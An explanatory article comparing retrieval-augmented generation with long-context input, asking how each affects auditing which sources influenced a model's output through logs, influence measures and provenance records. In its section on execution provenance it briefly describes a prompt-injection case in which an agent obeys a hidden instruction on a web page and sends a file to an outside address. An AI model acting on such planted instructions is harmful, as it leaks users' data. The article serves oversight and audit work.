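# Does replacing retrieval with long context make it harder to audit what influenced a model?

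## How documents reach a model and what an audit must show

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until the predictions are good. The model also learns many facts during training, which it can later state with no document in its input. It can also work from text supplied with the question, such as a contract, a batch of emails or web search results. A company that wants answers about its own records has to supply them, because private and recent material is missing from the training data.

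Developers supply documents to a model in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a search system picks a few passages from a collection and adds them to the model's input. In the long-context approach, developers put whole documents or collections into the input without first selecting passages. When an answer is wrong, or an automated system does something harmful, someone will want to know which document led to it. The evidence available to them may depend on how the documents reached the model.

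### Tokens and context windows

Models read and write text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens come to 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the text a model can take as input at one time, counted in tokens. *Context windows*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. It holds the user's question, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, attached files, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and whatever those tools return. The model's answer also counts towards the limit.

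The leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2 and its other recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The software directory TrustList gives the same figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra* for the successor, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Google opened its strongest model to outside developers the same month, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026). The comparison site AI Toolbox lists that model's window as 1,048,576 tokens, which is also the input limit Google gives for an earlier model in *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*.

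A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words by Google's ratio. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million-token window would hold about 2,500 pages.

### The retrieval pipeline

That is a lot of reading but a small part of what an organisation keeps. EnterpriseRAG-Bench, a test collection of company documents, has more than 500,000 of them and about 650 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 650 times over. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MEGAMEM*, describe a retrieval system built for collections of this size. It has more parts than most, but the order of the work is typical:

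1. Splitting. The system cuts each document into passages at headings and paragraph breaks, and cuts long paragraphs again. Each passage keeps its original wording and a note of where it came from.
2. Indexing. An embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. MegaMem also keeps a second index of short statements (a fact, a requirement, a decision) that a language model has extracted from the passages, each with a pointer back to its source.
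3. Querying. The system converts the user's question into the same kind of list and looks for the nearest matches. MegaMem rewrites the question in several other wordings too, and runs every version against both indexes.
4. Ranking. Each search produces its own ordered list. MegaMem merges them by giving a passage *w*/(60 + *rank*) points for every list in which it appears, where *w* is the weight of that list, and adding up the points. A second model then reads each surviving passage together with the question and reorders them.
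5. Assembling the prompt. The best passages go into the model's input until they reach a fixed budget. In one test the average input was about 2,000 tokens.
6. Answering. The model receives the question, the chosen passages and an instruction to rely only on them.

Other systems differ mostly in the second and third steps. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the embedding approach from older methods such as BM25, which match words and weight them by how often they occur. It also describes systems that search summaries of a document at several levels of detail.

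Retrieval filters out nearly all of the collection before it reaches the model. MegaMem's answering model received five documents per question on average. Those five are the candidate set, meaning all the sources that were in the model's input and so could have influenced the answer directly. MegaMem's extracted statements can influence the answer only indirectly, because they never reach the answering model but help determine which passages do. If the operator stores the query and the passages it returned in a retrieval log, anyone can later read the candidate set from that log, at least for a system that answers after a single search.

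The selection can also go wrong when the search misses a passage, which the model then cannot use. When Song and colleagues enlarged the searchable collection from 20 million to 250 million tokens, the share of needed documents that their system found fell from 84% to 67%, and the share of correct answers fell from 84% to 73.5%.

### Whole collections in the window

Long context removes most of this machinery. The developer joins the documents, adds the question and sends everything to the model. No ranking step can leave out the crucial page, and the model can compare parts of a document that no single search would have returned together. Long inputs also have uses that retrieval was not designed for. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes prompts with hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of worked examples of a task, which can make a model perform about as well as one given extra training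 on that task.

Li and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers and found conflicting results on whether long context gives better answers than retrieval. In one paper long context did better on every benchmark, while in another careful retrieval beat it. They attributed the conflict partly to small test sets, often around 200 questions each, and to a reliance on the simplest kind of retrieval. In their own larger comparison, long context generally did better, especially on stories and Wikipedia articles, but retrieval did better on dialogues. All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may well have changed.

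Longer inputs also make models less accurate. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the inputs grew, even where the models could still repeat the relevant part word for word. It also fell when the padding was only blank spaces. These were also older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and others of that time), but the problem persists. Anthropic warns developers in its current documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the input grows, which it calls "context rot".

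At the $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a question put to a full context window costs $8 for the input alone, while a retrieved selection of 2,000 tokens costs less than two cents. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, which brings the largest possible input to GPT-6 Astra to about $18. Caching makes it cheaper to ask many questions of the same documents, because the provider keeps the processed text and charges much less to reuse it, at 20 cents per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Retrieval requires building an index first, which took Song and colleagues about five and a half days for 250 million tokens.

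A developer with one long contract, or a few hundred pages that users query all day, has good reasons to load everything into the context. Half a million documents won't fit, so a developer with that many still needs retrieval.

### Agents do both

Agents fit neither description, and they account for a growing share of use. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a file reader and deciding what to do next from the results. It retrieves many times and keeps what it finds. Anthropic says that each turn's input contains the whole history so far, including earlier tool results, and that each output becomes part of the next input. An agent that runs forty searches and gets 5,000 tokens back from each will have 200,000 tokens of results in its window when it writes its conclusion. There may be forty separate retrieval logs by then, and the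 deciding influence could be a passage from any of those searches or the combination of two results from different searches.

The context window contains more than search results. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes what enters the window before the user types anything. In the documentation's example, this includes a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, which the user never sees, and 680 tokens of notes that the model wrote for itself in previous sessions. These notes can influence the model's current work as much as a document the user attached.

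Long sessions eventually fill even a million-token window. Many products then use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter version, so a document may remain only as a line in a summary. Ordinary chat products also combine retrieval with long context. In Anthropic's consumer app, folders called Projects use retrieval, while long conversations stay in the window until automatic summarising begins. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days and direct hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Each subagent may read documents that the lead agent receives only as a report.

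### Exposure, support and influence

People who ask which sources were "behind" an output may be asking about exposure, support, or influence. Exposure means only that the source was in the model's input. Support means that the source backs up what the output says. Influence means that without the source, the output would have been different or less likely.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the input contains two documents. One is an encyclopedia entry that names Berlin as the capital. The other is a review of a concert in Berlin that mentions the city but not capitals. The model answers "Berlin". It learned this in training and would have given the same answer without the documents.

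The model was exposed to both documents because both were in the input. Only the encyclopedia entry supports the answer. Neither document influenced it, because the model would still answer "Berlin" if the user deleted both and asked again. If the input also included a developer's note asking for one-word replies, and the model would have written a full sentence without it, the note would have influenced the output without supporting anything in it.

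| Text in the input | Exposure | Support | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | yes | yes | no |
| Concert review | yes | no | no |
| Note asking for one-word replies | yes | no | yes |

To express influence in probabilities, let *C* be everything in the input, *s* one source and *y* the output. The influence of *s* on *y* is the gap between P(*y* | *C*), the probability that the model produces *y* from the full input, and P(*y* | *C* without *s*), the probability that it produces *y* with the source removed. For the encyclopedia entry, both probabilities are close to 1, so the gap is close to zero. Probabilities work better here than a single rerun because models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the source. Context attribution methods estimate this gap, or something like it, for each part of an input.

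Exposure, support and influence require different evidence. Showing exposure requires a saved copy of the input. A careful reader can check support by comparing the source with the output, even years later and without access to the model. Influence depends on what the model would have written from a different input, so establishing it usually requires running the model again or examining its internals.

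A document can support a model's answer without having influenced it, most often because the model already knew the answer from its weights. Researchers have to control for this. Before comparing retrieval with long context, Li and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o could answer correctly with no documents, because a correct answer to one of them would not have shown that the documents helped. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that a model can also fail to use relevant text in its input, even when it can find that text. On 1,000 general-knowledge problems padded to 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could repeat the relevant text exactly in 970 cases, but its accuracy still fell by 24.2%.

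A record of one of these can easily be mistaken for a record of another. After MegaMem produces its final answer, a separate step checks which of the loaded documents directly support the claims in it, which cuts the average list from five documents to 2.3. Song and colleagues describe the discarded documents as "unsupported or unused". The check can establish only the first, since it compares a finished answer with the documents and never tests what the model would have written without them. It would drop a passage that influenced the answer without supporting any sentence in it, and it could keep a passage that the model ignored. Similarly, a citation to the encyclopedia entry in the Berlin case would be correct but not faithful to where the answer came from.

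How much this matters depends on who is asking. A user who wants to know whether an answer is true needs a source that supports it. The encyclopedia entry is enough to confirm Germany's capital, regardless of how the model produced its answer.

A developer trying to fix a wrong answer first checks exposure, meaning whether the right passage reached the model. If it didn't, the search is at fault. Otherwise, the developer checks influence, to find out whether the model ignored that passage or followed an outdated one.

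Someone investigating an incident, such as an agent sending confidential files to a stranger, needs evidence of exposure to narrow down the possible causes, then evidence of influence to identify the email or web page that led the agent to send the files. Support matters little here because sending a file involves no claim that a source could back up.

The evidence a regulator needs depends on the rule. If the rule forbids certain medical records from entering the system, proof of exposure is enough to show a breach. If it forbids a lender from refusing a loan on certain grounds, the regulator has to show that the forbidden information affected the refusal, because exposure shows only that it could have.

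On its face, a retrieval log records what a model was exposed to, and it is usually short. The questions are how much that record helps an overseer determine what influenced the model, and whether an overseer who must account for a million tokens of input loses the record, the ability to trace influence from exposure, or neither.

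## The case that long context loses a record retrieval leaves

Retrieval can leave a short list of the passages that reached the model. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a paper on answering questions about long documents, calls this "provenance by construction", because the retrieved passages serve as the evidence for the answer. With long context, the only record is the collection itself. The complaint is that nobody can read it, and that no one checked the documents individually before they went in.

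### The original claim

The idea that retrieval leaves a record dates back to the paper that introduced the method, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In it, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named two open problems for language models, which were showing where their answers came from and updating their knowledge of the world. Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and retrieved a few for each question (five or ten in training). The passages were ordinary text, so people could read what the model received and change it by editing the index. Lewis and colleagues called this readability "a form of interpretability".

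"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested whether swapping a model's retrieval index would change its answers. It listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with a copy of Wikipedia from each date. With the 2016 copy, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders. The weights stayed the same, so the change of sources must have changed the answers. This is good evidence that the collection as a whole influenced the model, but it doesn't show the influence of any single passage.

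For single passages, the 2020 design offered something that most later systems lack. In one version, the model read each retrieved passage separately, and the system mixed the resulting predictions for every token:

P(next token) = Σ P(*z* | question) × P(next token | question, *z*, text so far)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*, and P(*z* | question) is the search weight of each one. The same numbers show how much each passage contributed to a token. Suppose passages A and B have equal search weights, and the model would write "Sun" with probability 0.6 after reading A and 0.1 after reading B. A's share of that token is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

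Lewis and colleagues plotted these shares for a text about Ernest Hemingway. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated when the model wrote "Sun", and a different passage dominated at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the shares became more even across passages. The model could apparently finish the titles from knowledge in its weights, and a similar model without retrieval completed "The Sun" correctly.

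Systems that join all the passages into one input, like the pipeline described earlier, don't produce these shares. The only part of the 2020 claim that still applies to them is the readable list of sources, so the case for retrieval depends on what that list contains and how short it is.

### What a good retrieval log holds

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of dispute that a log is needed to settle. A purchasing agent approves a vendor under a risk threshold in company policy. Six months later, an auditor notices that the threshold was out of date. The company had revised the policy, but the archived version was still in the same index as the current one. The search worked as designed in returning the old text, which was relevant to the question. There was no record of which version the agent had read.

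A list of document titles would not have helped here. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller specification, which it calls retrieval provenance: the passages, their parent documents, their similarity scores and the access filter that applied to the search. It adds the version of the embedding model, because scores from two different embedding models are not comparable. The same record should hold the prompt, the template that combined it with the passages, and the model's settings. Putting this together with the fields that Sulpovar and colleagues propose gives a log along these lines:

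| Field | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|
| Query | Shows what the system was looking for, and whether bad wording led it to the wrong passages |
| Passage identifier | Leads to the exact text that the search returned |
| Document version | Separates the current policy from its predecessor |
| Rank and score | Shows whether a passage was a close match or barely made the list |
| Time | Lets the auditor apply the permissions and versions in force on that day |
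| Permission check | Shows whose access rights the search used |
| Embedding model, prompt template and model settings | Help the auditor repeat the search and rebuild the input |

For searches of the open web, *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends archiving the content of the ranked pages, their addresses, the search settings and the user's location, along with a hash of each page. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the page's text, and it changes if anyone edits that text. It can prove that a surviving copy matches the original, but it can't be used to recover a page that has disappeared.

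Identifiers can locate text to the exact character. In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave every piece of text in an agent's history an address made up of the event, the field within it, and the start and end characters. Passages cut along these boundaries also worked better for search than fixed 512-token blocks. The share of queries for which all the needed evidence fitted into 2,048 tokens rose by 19 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from leaving out chat messages, which by design held none of the evidence.

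The log has to store the results as well as the query, because running the same search again may return different documents. Sulpovar and colleagues repeated 50 queries over a synthetic collection of 1,060 documents. For 80% of the queries, an embedding search with a common approximate index returned different sets of documents from run to run. The overlap between runs, measured as the number of shared documents divided by the number that appeared in either run, averaged 0.61 and fell as low as 0.21. BM25, which matches words, returned the same documents every time. Other index settings would give other figures, and Sulpovar's company develops the software that the paper proposes.

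Logs in actual use record different things. *ragR* (2026) describes a retrieval package for the programming language R that saves the question, the final prompt, the answer, the identifiers and full texts of the passages, the model names and the time. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for software logs, lists fields for the query, the data source and the retrieved documents, with at least an identifier and a score for each document. Neither list includes a document version or a permission check. An operator who recorded only those fields could settle the vendor dispute only if the saved text or the identifier distinguished the two versions of the policy.

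If the log records the right fields, ordinary software can do part of the audit. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, includes seven checks that compare a retrieval log with a dated snapshot of the collection, without using a language model. Among other things, they test whether the documents were current on the day of the decision, whether the search stayed within the user's access rights and whether the evidence it found reached the final input. If the log lacks the data a check needs, the check returns "unknown" instead of a pass.

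### Ninety seconds or fifty hours

A short selection of five 100-token passages comes to about 375 words, at 75 words per 100 tokens. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 90 seconds to read them. At the same rates, a full window of a million tokens takes 50 hours.

| | Five passages | Full context window |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Words | 375 | 750,000 |
| Reading time | 1.5 minutes | 50 hours |
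| Candidate passages | 5 | 10,000 |
| Pairs of passages | 10 | about 50 million |

The number of pairs matters because two passages can together have an effect that neither has alone. If one passage gives a deadline and another gives a later delivery date, an agent might conclude that a supplier broke a contract. An auditor can quickly compare all ten pairs among five passages.

Both lists include every source that could have influenced the output directly, but only the list of five is short enough for a person to check by hand. Keyword search helps with the long list when the auditor knows what to look for, such as an unusual figure that reappears in the answer. It helps much less with text that influences an output without resembling it, like the note asking for one-word replies in the Berlin example. Software can also narrow down the 10,000 passages, though usually by running the model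 many more times.

Retrieval's advantage comes from giving the auditor a short list, which it doesn't always do. MegaMem's average input of 2,000 tokens takes six minutes to read. The agent that ran forty searches and kept 200,000 tokens of results would give its auditor ten hours of reading. The auditor would at least have the forty queries, which show what the agent was looking for at each step and are a better starting point than an undivided block of text.

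### A gate in front of the model

A log is useful after something has gone wrong, but retrieval also lets the operator block a document before the model sees it. The search handles documents individually, on behalf of a particular user, and can drop any that the user has no right to read. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an access decision made during the search applies to every response the system generates from the results.

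*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes such a gate. It compares the label on a document with the role and current assignments of whoever requests it, then permits or denies the request. The test case has 105 documents and 24 agents, which makes 2,520 decisions. The gate follows fixed rules, so the same request with the same label always gets the same result, and an auditor can recompute any decision. The labels are the weak point, because a wrong label consistently produces a wrong decision.

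The gate can also exclude outdated versions and deleted documents. Sulpovar and colleagues designed a system in which people approve documents before they become eligible, and the search covers only approved, current versions. They tested it on 30 queries, with both outdated and current versions among the documents. Selecting from the approved, current documents gave acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 90 to 93% for BM25 search, and used about a third as many input tokens. With only 30 queries, that difference is one or two answers, so the test is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measure of the benefit.

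The context window has no equivalent built in. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next, and compared the places where such agents can keep it. They concluded that the context window has "the weakest affordances of all" for governance, and they gave three reasons:

- It has no lasting identity. The window resets between sessions, so there is no stable object to which an auditor can return.
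- It has no provenance. A token carries no mark of its source or authority unless someone adds one.
- It has no real deletion. Text drops out when the window moves on, and nobody records the removal as an erasure.

A retrieved passage is easier to trace, because in principle it always has a source. But Ding and colleagues criticize retrieval too, because a standard index of embeddings doesn't record who may read a passage, when it expired or what it replaced. Deleting a document from the index stops future searches from finding it, but leaves any copies in saved prompts and summaries. Sulpovar and colleagues similarly write that "retrieval is not governance". Retrieval provides a natural place for these controls, but the operator still has to build them.

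A developer can check that a user is allowed to see documents before loading them into the context window, but this single check covers all the documents for every question that follows. In a session that lasts for days, the window may still hold a file after the user has lost the right to see it. A search would check the user's access again each time.

### Labels that end up covering everything

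Security engineers can control information without knowing exactly how a program used it. They label each source with its restrictions and require every output to inherit the labels of its inputs. With a conventional program, they can often follow separate streams of data and label each output according to the data that went into it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this is hard with language models because they mix all their inputs, and separating the contributions of different sources is still a research problem. For now, the safe assumption is that everything in the input affected the output.

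*APPA* (2026), which proposes a system of this kind for agents, defines a label as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the information and *t* is its level of trust. For an output based on *n* sources, the rule amounts to:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ and *t* = the lowest of *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ

Only people with the right to read every source may read the output, and the output is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy source. Adding a source can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it.

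Suppose a sales assistant asks about the company's returns policy. If the input holds five passages from the sales handbook, the whole sales team may read the answer. If it holds the company's entire archive, it includes a personnel file that only the personnel department may open and a memo that only the lawyers may open. No one belongs to both groups, so *R* is empty. The rule still prevents leaks, but only by forbidding anyone to see any answer, even a harmless one about returns.

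If roughly one passage in a thousand carries a restriction that rules out the user, and such passages turn up at random, the chance that five passages include at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5%. For 10,000 passages it is 99.995%. Searches don't pick passages at random, and a question about salaries would return restricted files far more often, but most questions aren't about salaries.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) acknowledges the problem, calling the rule "sound" but possibly "overly conservative". It cites work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced a response and then regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful and can carry fewer restrictions. Their method in effect reduces a long input to a short selection, which gives some support to selecting the input in the first place.

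### What the argument assumes

This argument assumes that the log is complete. A retrieval log covers only what came through the search, which may not be the whole input. Logging can also fail. The audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could omit files that the assistant had read. The operator also has to be honest, because an operator that controls its own log can edit it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found commercial technology in production for fifteen of them, but its favourable ratings hold only when the company running the model cooperates.

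The argument also depends on the assumption that a short list of candidates is nearly as good as knowing which one influenced the output. That is reasonable in the vendor case, because the two versions of the policy would have led to different decisions. Even if the search had returned both, the auditor could compare their thresholds with the decision and see which one fits.

A retrieval log is less useful for tracing influence when several passages support the same answer, or when the model didn't need any of them. Lewis and colleagues found the second problem in their original system. On one set of questions, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, but the model presumably also drew on knowledge in its weights. An auditor with a perfect log of such an answer could read every passage and still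 not know whether any of them had made a difference.

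## The case that the loss is small or avoidable

There are two arguments that auditors lose little when long context replaces retrieval. The first is that a retrieval log never showed what influenced an answer, so losing it matters less than it seems. The second is that the software around the model produces the records, so a developer who wants one for a long prompt can build it. A person could accept the first argument and still doubt that anyone will build the replacement. Most of the evidence comes from research on other questions, such as outdated answers or the design of agent logs, so it supports premises of these arguments but does not settle how retrieval compares with long context.

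### Logs record exposure

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied how models use web search results. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. In one test they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

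A log of that search would list 18 pages, but the model had seen only the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. Luna answered from such extracts alone in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. A log of page addresses would therefore overstate what the model saw, let alone what influenced it.

Having the whole page in the input doesn't guarantee that the model uses it either. Walters and colleagues put a current Wikipedia page into the prompt and asked about an outdated sports claim. Two larger models almost never endorsed the claim, but the small model qwen3-8b did so in 8 of 49 cases. The researchers also tracked qwen3-8b's internal predictions when a page named a player's new club. In the failures, the new club ranked above the old one for part of the computation, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The page apparently had some influence, but too little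 to change the answer.

A search log can also list sources that an answer didn't need. Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly without searching, presumably by inference or guesswork. If it had searched first, the log would have listed sources for those answers too.

A retrieval log looks the same in all these cases. To find out whether a passage mattered, an auditor has to measure its influence separately, as with long context. But with the log, the auditor has only five passages to test instead of 10,000. The argument shows that a log isn't evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the log is no help in finding it.

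### What a search leaves out

Retrieval also shapes an answer by omission. Suppose a company has a contract that gives it 30 days to pay a supplier's invoices, and a later amendment changes this to 60. An employee asks, "How long do we have to pay this supplier's invoices?" The search ranks the company's passages, and the top five go to the model:

| Rank | Passage | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
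| 1 | Contract, clause 7: the customer pays each invoice within 30 days | yes |
| 2 | Accounts department's guide to paying suppliers | yes |
| 3 | Email from the supplier about a late invoice | yes |
| 4 | Contract, clause 8: interest on late payments | yes |
| 5 | Template for approving invoices | yes |
| 9 | Amendment: in clause 7, "60" replaces "30" | no |

The amendment ranks ninth because it mentions neither invoices nor payment. The model answers "30 days", and the contract supports that answer. Every passage in the log is genuine, and the employee is allowed to read them all. An auditor could read the whole log without learning that an amendment exists.

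The earlier definition of influence compares the output with and without a source that was in the input. For a missing source *s*, an auditor can add it to the input and compare P(*y* | *C*) with P(*y* | *C* with *s* added). If the model answers "30 days" with probability 0.95 from the five passages and 0.05 once the amendment is added, leaving out the amendment raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.90. But every document that the search did not return is a possible *s*, and in a collection of half a million documents, nobody can test them all.

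Searches have trouble with amended documents. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a question about it is almost equally similar to both versions. Similarity alone therefore can't identify the current one. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, wrote 100 questions about software documentation that exists in several versions. A standard system that retrieved the five most similar passages answered 58% correctly, and one that kept track of versions answered 90%. Some of the standard system's errors came from mixing versions rather than missing one. Others came from questions such as when a function was removed, which depend on what a later version no longer contains.

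Answers can be much less accurate when retrieval misses a needed page. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares answers based on the top three retrieved pages of a long document with answers based on exactly the right pages. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy was 35 to 39 points lower with the retrieved pages when a needed page was missing, but only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when none were.

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded the collection behind a search system from one part of a web archive to seven, keeping the model, the prompt and the number of retrieved documents the same. They asked each question twice with each collection, to separate the effect of the collection from the model's ordinary variation. On 40 of 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one. In one case, the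 answer changed from *The Devastator* to *The Executor*, a different ship. Overall accuracy changed by only 1.5 points, because improvements and new errors nearly cancelled out. New documents can change an answer by entering the top results or by pushing others out, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Finding the missing amendment

To find the amendment, the auditor has to repeat the search as it ran on the day and read past the fifth result. That requires three things:

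- The query, in every wording the system used. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a search system can't reach from evidence that it never asks for. When the researchers made their system keep track of which parts of a question were still open, failures due to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 on one test set, with the same search engine and collection.
- The ranking model and its settings. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran the same queries with three embedding models. Any two of them shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents on average.
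- A snapshot of the index. Wang, Tallent and colleagues also added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920. On average, a fifth of the original top 50 dropped out of the results. The documents that remained kept their order, so the new arrivals had displaced the others without reshuffling them.

With these, the auditor runs the query, checks that the same five passages come back, and continues down the ranking to the amendment in ninth place. Adding the amendment to the input and rerunning the model shows whether its absence explains the answer. *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that saves the query and the index version with every validated output. According to the paper, this isn't enough to rerun the agent's reasoning exactly, which would also require a record of the model and its state.

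Even a perfect rerun of the search can miss the cause. The user's permissions may have excluded the amendment before ranking began, so the auditor also needs the access rules that applied at the time. Or the amendment may never have entered the index in readable form. *Tessera* (2026) traced the evidence for 5,883 questions from the original web pages to the model, and the evidence reached the model for only 59.5% of them. For 449 questions, at least one piece of evidence was missing from every stored passage, usually because the software that extracted the text had dropped a table cell, a table header or a caption. No search of that index could have found the missing evidence, so the auditor would have to compare the index with the original documents.

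An operator could make the common cases easier to audit by logging the passages that ranked just below the cutoff. MegaMem, Song and colleagues' system, already separates its search candidates from the evidence it loads. Saving the identifiers of the top 50 candidates would take a few kilobytes per question. That log would include an amendment ranked ninth but not one ranked 900th.

All of this assumes an honest search service. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *V3DB* that a service could hide unfavourable documents or answer from an old index, and that a client who sees only the results would struggle to notice. In their design, the service publishes a short cryptographic commitment to each version of its index before answering any queries. If a client disputes a result, the service produces a proof that running the published search procedure on the committed version gives exactly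 the results the client received. The client can check the proof in milliseconds without seeing the collection. But the proof would also pass in the contract example, where the search worked as designed and still left out the amendment.

### When the amendment is in the input

If the developer loads the supplier's whole file into the context window, the amendment is in the input. An auditor can confirm that with a text search, without reconstructing a retrieval ranking. The auditor still has to find out whether the model used the amendment.

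Models sometimes answer with outdated information even when the update is in their context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models long histories in which values kept changing and asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, failed 333 times on one set of tests, and 331 of those wrong answers were old values of the right item. On a similar set, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state could usually identify the current value even when the model answered with an old one, so the model had taken in the update but failed to select it.

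Larger models failed only on harder tests. Given warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations each, GPT-5.6 Sol reported the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Both were right in all 40 when the prompt stated the final state directly. Applying one amendment to a contract is much easier than tracking thousands of operations. In tests where a few revised constraints determined the best purchase or schedule, four reasoning models chose correctly in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the remaining responses were invalid or cut off, not wrong choices. A strong model that has the amendment in its input will probably use it, but an auditor who needs to know whether it did still has to test.

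Long context's advantage here depends on whether someone loaded the right files. If the amendment was in a different folder, it is missing from the window too, because of a person's choice or a program's rule instead of a ranking. When the collection is too large for the window, something has to select from it. Long context does best on omissions when the complete file fits and the developer loaded all of it.

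### Execution provenance and evidence tracing

The other argument is that auditability depends on the records kept by the surrounding system. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such records for agents and distinguishes two things a record can describe.

Execution provenance is a structured account of a run. It includes the documents, tool outputs and messages involved, the agent's steps, and the relations among them, such as which step used or produced which text. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of the same run. It keeps links that show whether a piece of evidence supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim or action, or whether its content went into one. It leaves out links that show only what caused a step or what a step used.

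A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to send a file to an outside address, and it obeys. The page caused the action but gave no good reason for it, so an auditor who looked only for supporting evidence would miss the most important document in the run. Two runs could also have the same supporting evidence but reach their results by different routes.

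Wang and colleagues also ask how anyone could come to know each kind of link:

- Software can log some links directly, such as the fact that a tool returned a certain text.
- A person or a model has to infer others afterwards. Whether a passage supports a claim is a judgment, and whether a step depended on a passage usually requires replaying the run, removing the passage, or tracking how information flowed.
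- The agent declares some links itself, for example by citing a source. The survey treats these as the weakest, since a model can cite a passage that it didn't use.

So more detailed logging can't reveal dependence. Wang and colleagues advise anyone building an auditable agent to log each step rather than every token, and to spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and on careful human labelling. This supports the point above about retrieval logs, and it applies equally to a record of a long prompt.

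The survey covers 71 works, of which 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. Wang and colleagues started from fifteen works and followed citations in both directions, so they may have missed research outside those networks, and they had no independent second reviewer. They report three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses of it, such as checking claims, debugging, enforcing safety rules and auditing. None of the 25 entries in their catalogue of benchmarks tests the complete chain from evidence to final action. They also found little reported protection against someone altering the record later.

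The last gap matters most to an outside auditor, because the company under investigation usually holds the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a design for closing this gap, a ledger of events that would reveal tampering. All three gaps affect both agents that search and agents that load everything. They support the claim that the surrounding system determines what an auditor can learn, but they also suggest most developers haven't built the system this argument relies on.

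### An input record for a long prompt

For a long prompt, the missing piece is a table of contents. The software that assembles the prompt knows which documents it is joining, and it could write down one row for each:

| Source identifier | Version hash | Start token | End token |
|---|---|---|---|
| system-prompt | 9f2c… | 0 | 4,199 |
| supplier-contract | a81e… | 4,200 | 21,349 |
| supplier-contract-amendment-1 | 3bd0… | 21,350 | 22,107 |
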